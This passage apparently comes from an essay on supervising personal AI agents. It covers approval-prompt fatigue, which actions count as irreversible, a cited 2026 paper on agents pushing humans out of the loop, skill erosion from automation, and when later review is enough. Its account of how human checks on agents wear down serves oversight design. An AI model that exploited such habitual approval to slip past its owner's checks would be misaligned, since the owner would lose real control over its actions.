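That figure is probably too low for a personal agent. Nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample were software engineering, where, as Anthropic acknowledges, people can test and compare the results before releasing them. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and a personal agent may send a lot of email. If 20 of its 200 daily actions are messages to other people, the owner faces 140 prompts a week and will soon be approving them out of habit. Standing permission for routine messages would reduce the number of prompts but let some mistakes through.

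*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its output afterwards, so they need to be able to supervise it while it works. It also argues that relying on automation erodes the skills that supervision requires, a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. For example, an owner who hasn't prepared an invoice for two years is less likely to notice a mistake in one.

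The first argument is persuasive, given how many errors people missed in the browser study. But live supervision isn't possible for an agent that works at night, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves describe how repeated prompts make people stop paying attention. Their remedies include pauses at strategic moments, interfaces that help people regain their grasp of the work, and rotating the reviewers. Someone with one mailbox can't rotate reviewers as a company can, but could still prepare an occasional invoice by hand to stay in practice. The evidence on fading skills comes from other uses of automation and AI, so it isn't clear how quickly the owner of an always-on agent would lose the ability to check its work.

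Later review is enough when the owner could still correct a mistake with little trouble after the longest time they are likely to go without checking. If the owner checks every evening, the agent can usually move a private appointment from Thursday to Friday without asking. It shouldn't send an invoice to the owner's best client without approval, because the client may read it within minutes. If the agent finds the invoice unsent at two in the morning, it should save a draft and ask the owner at breakfast.
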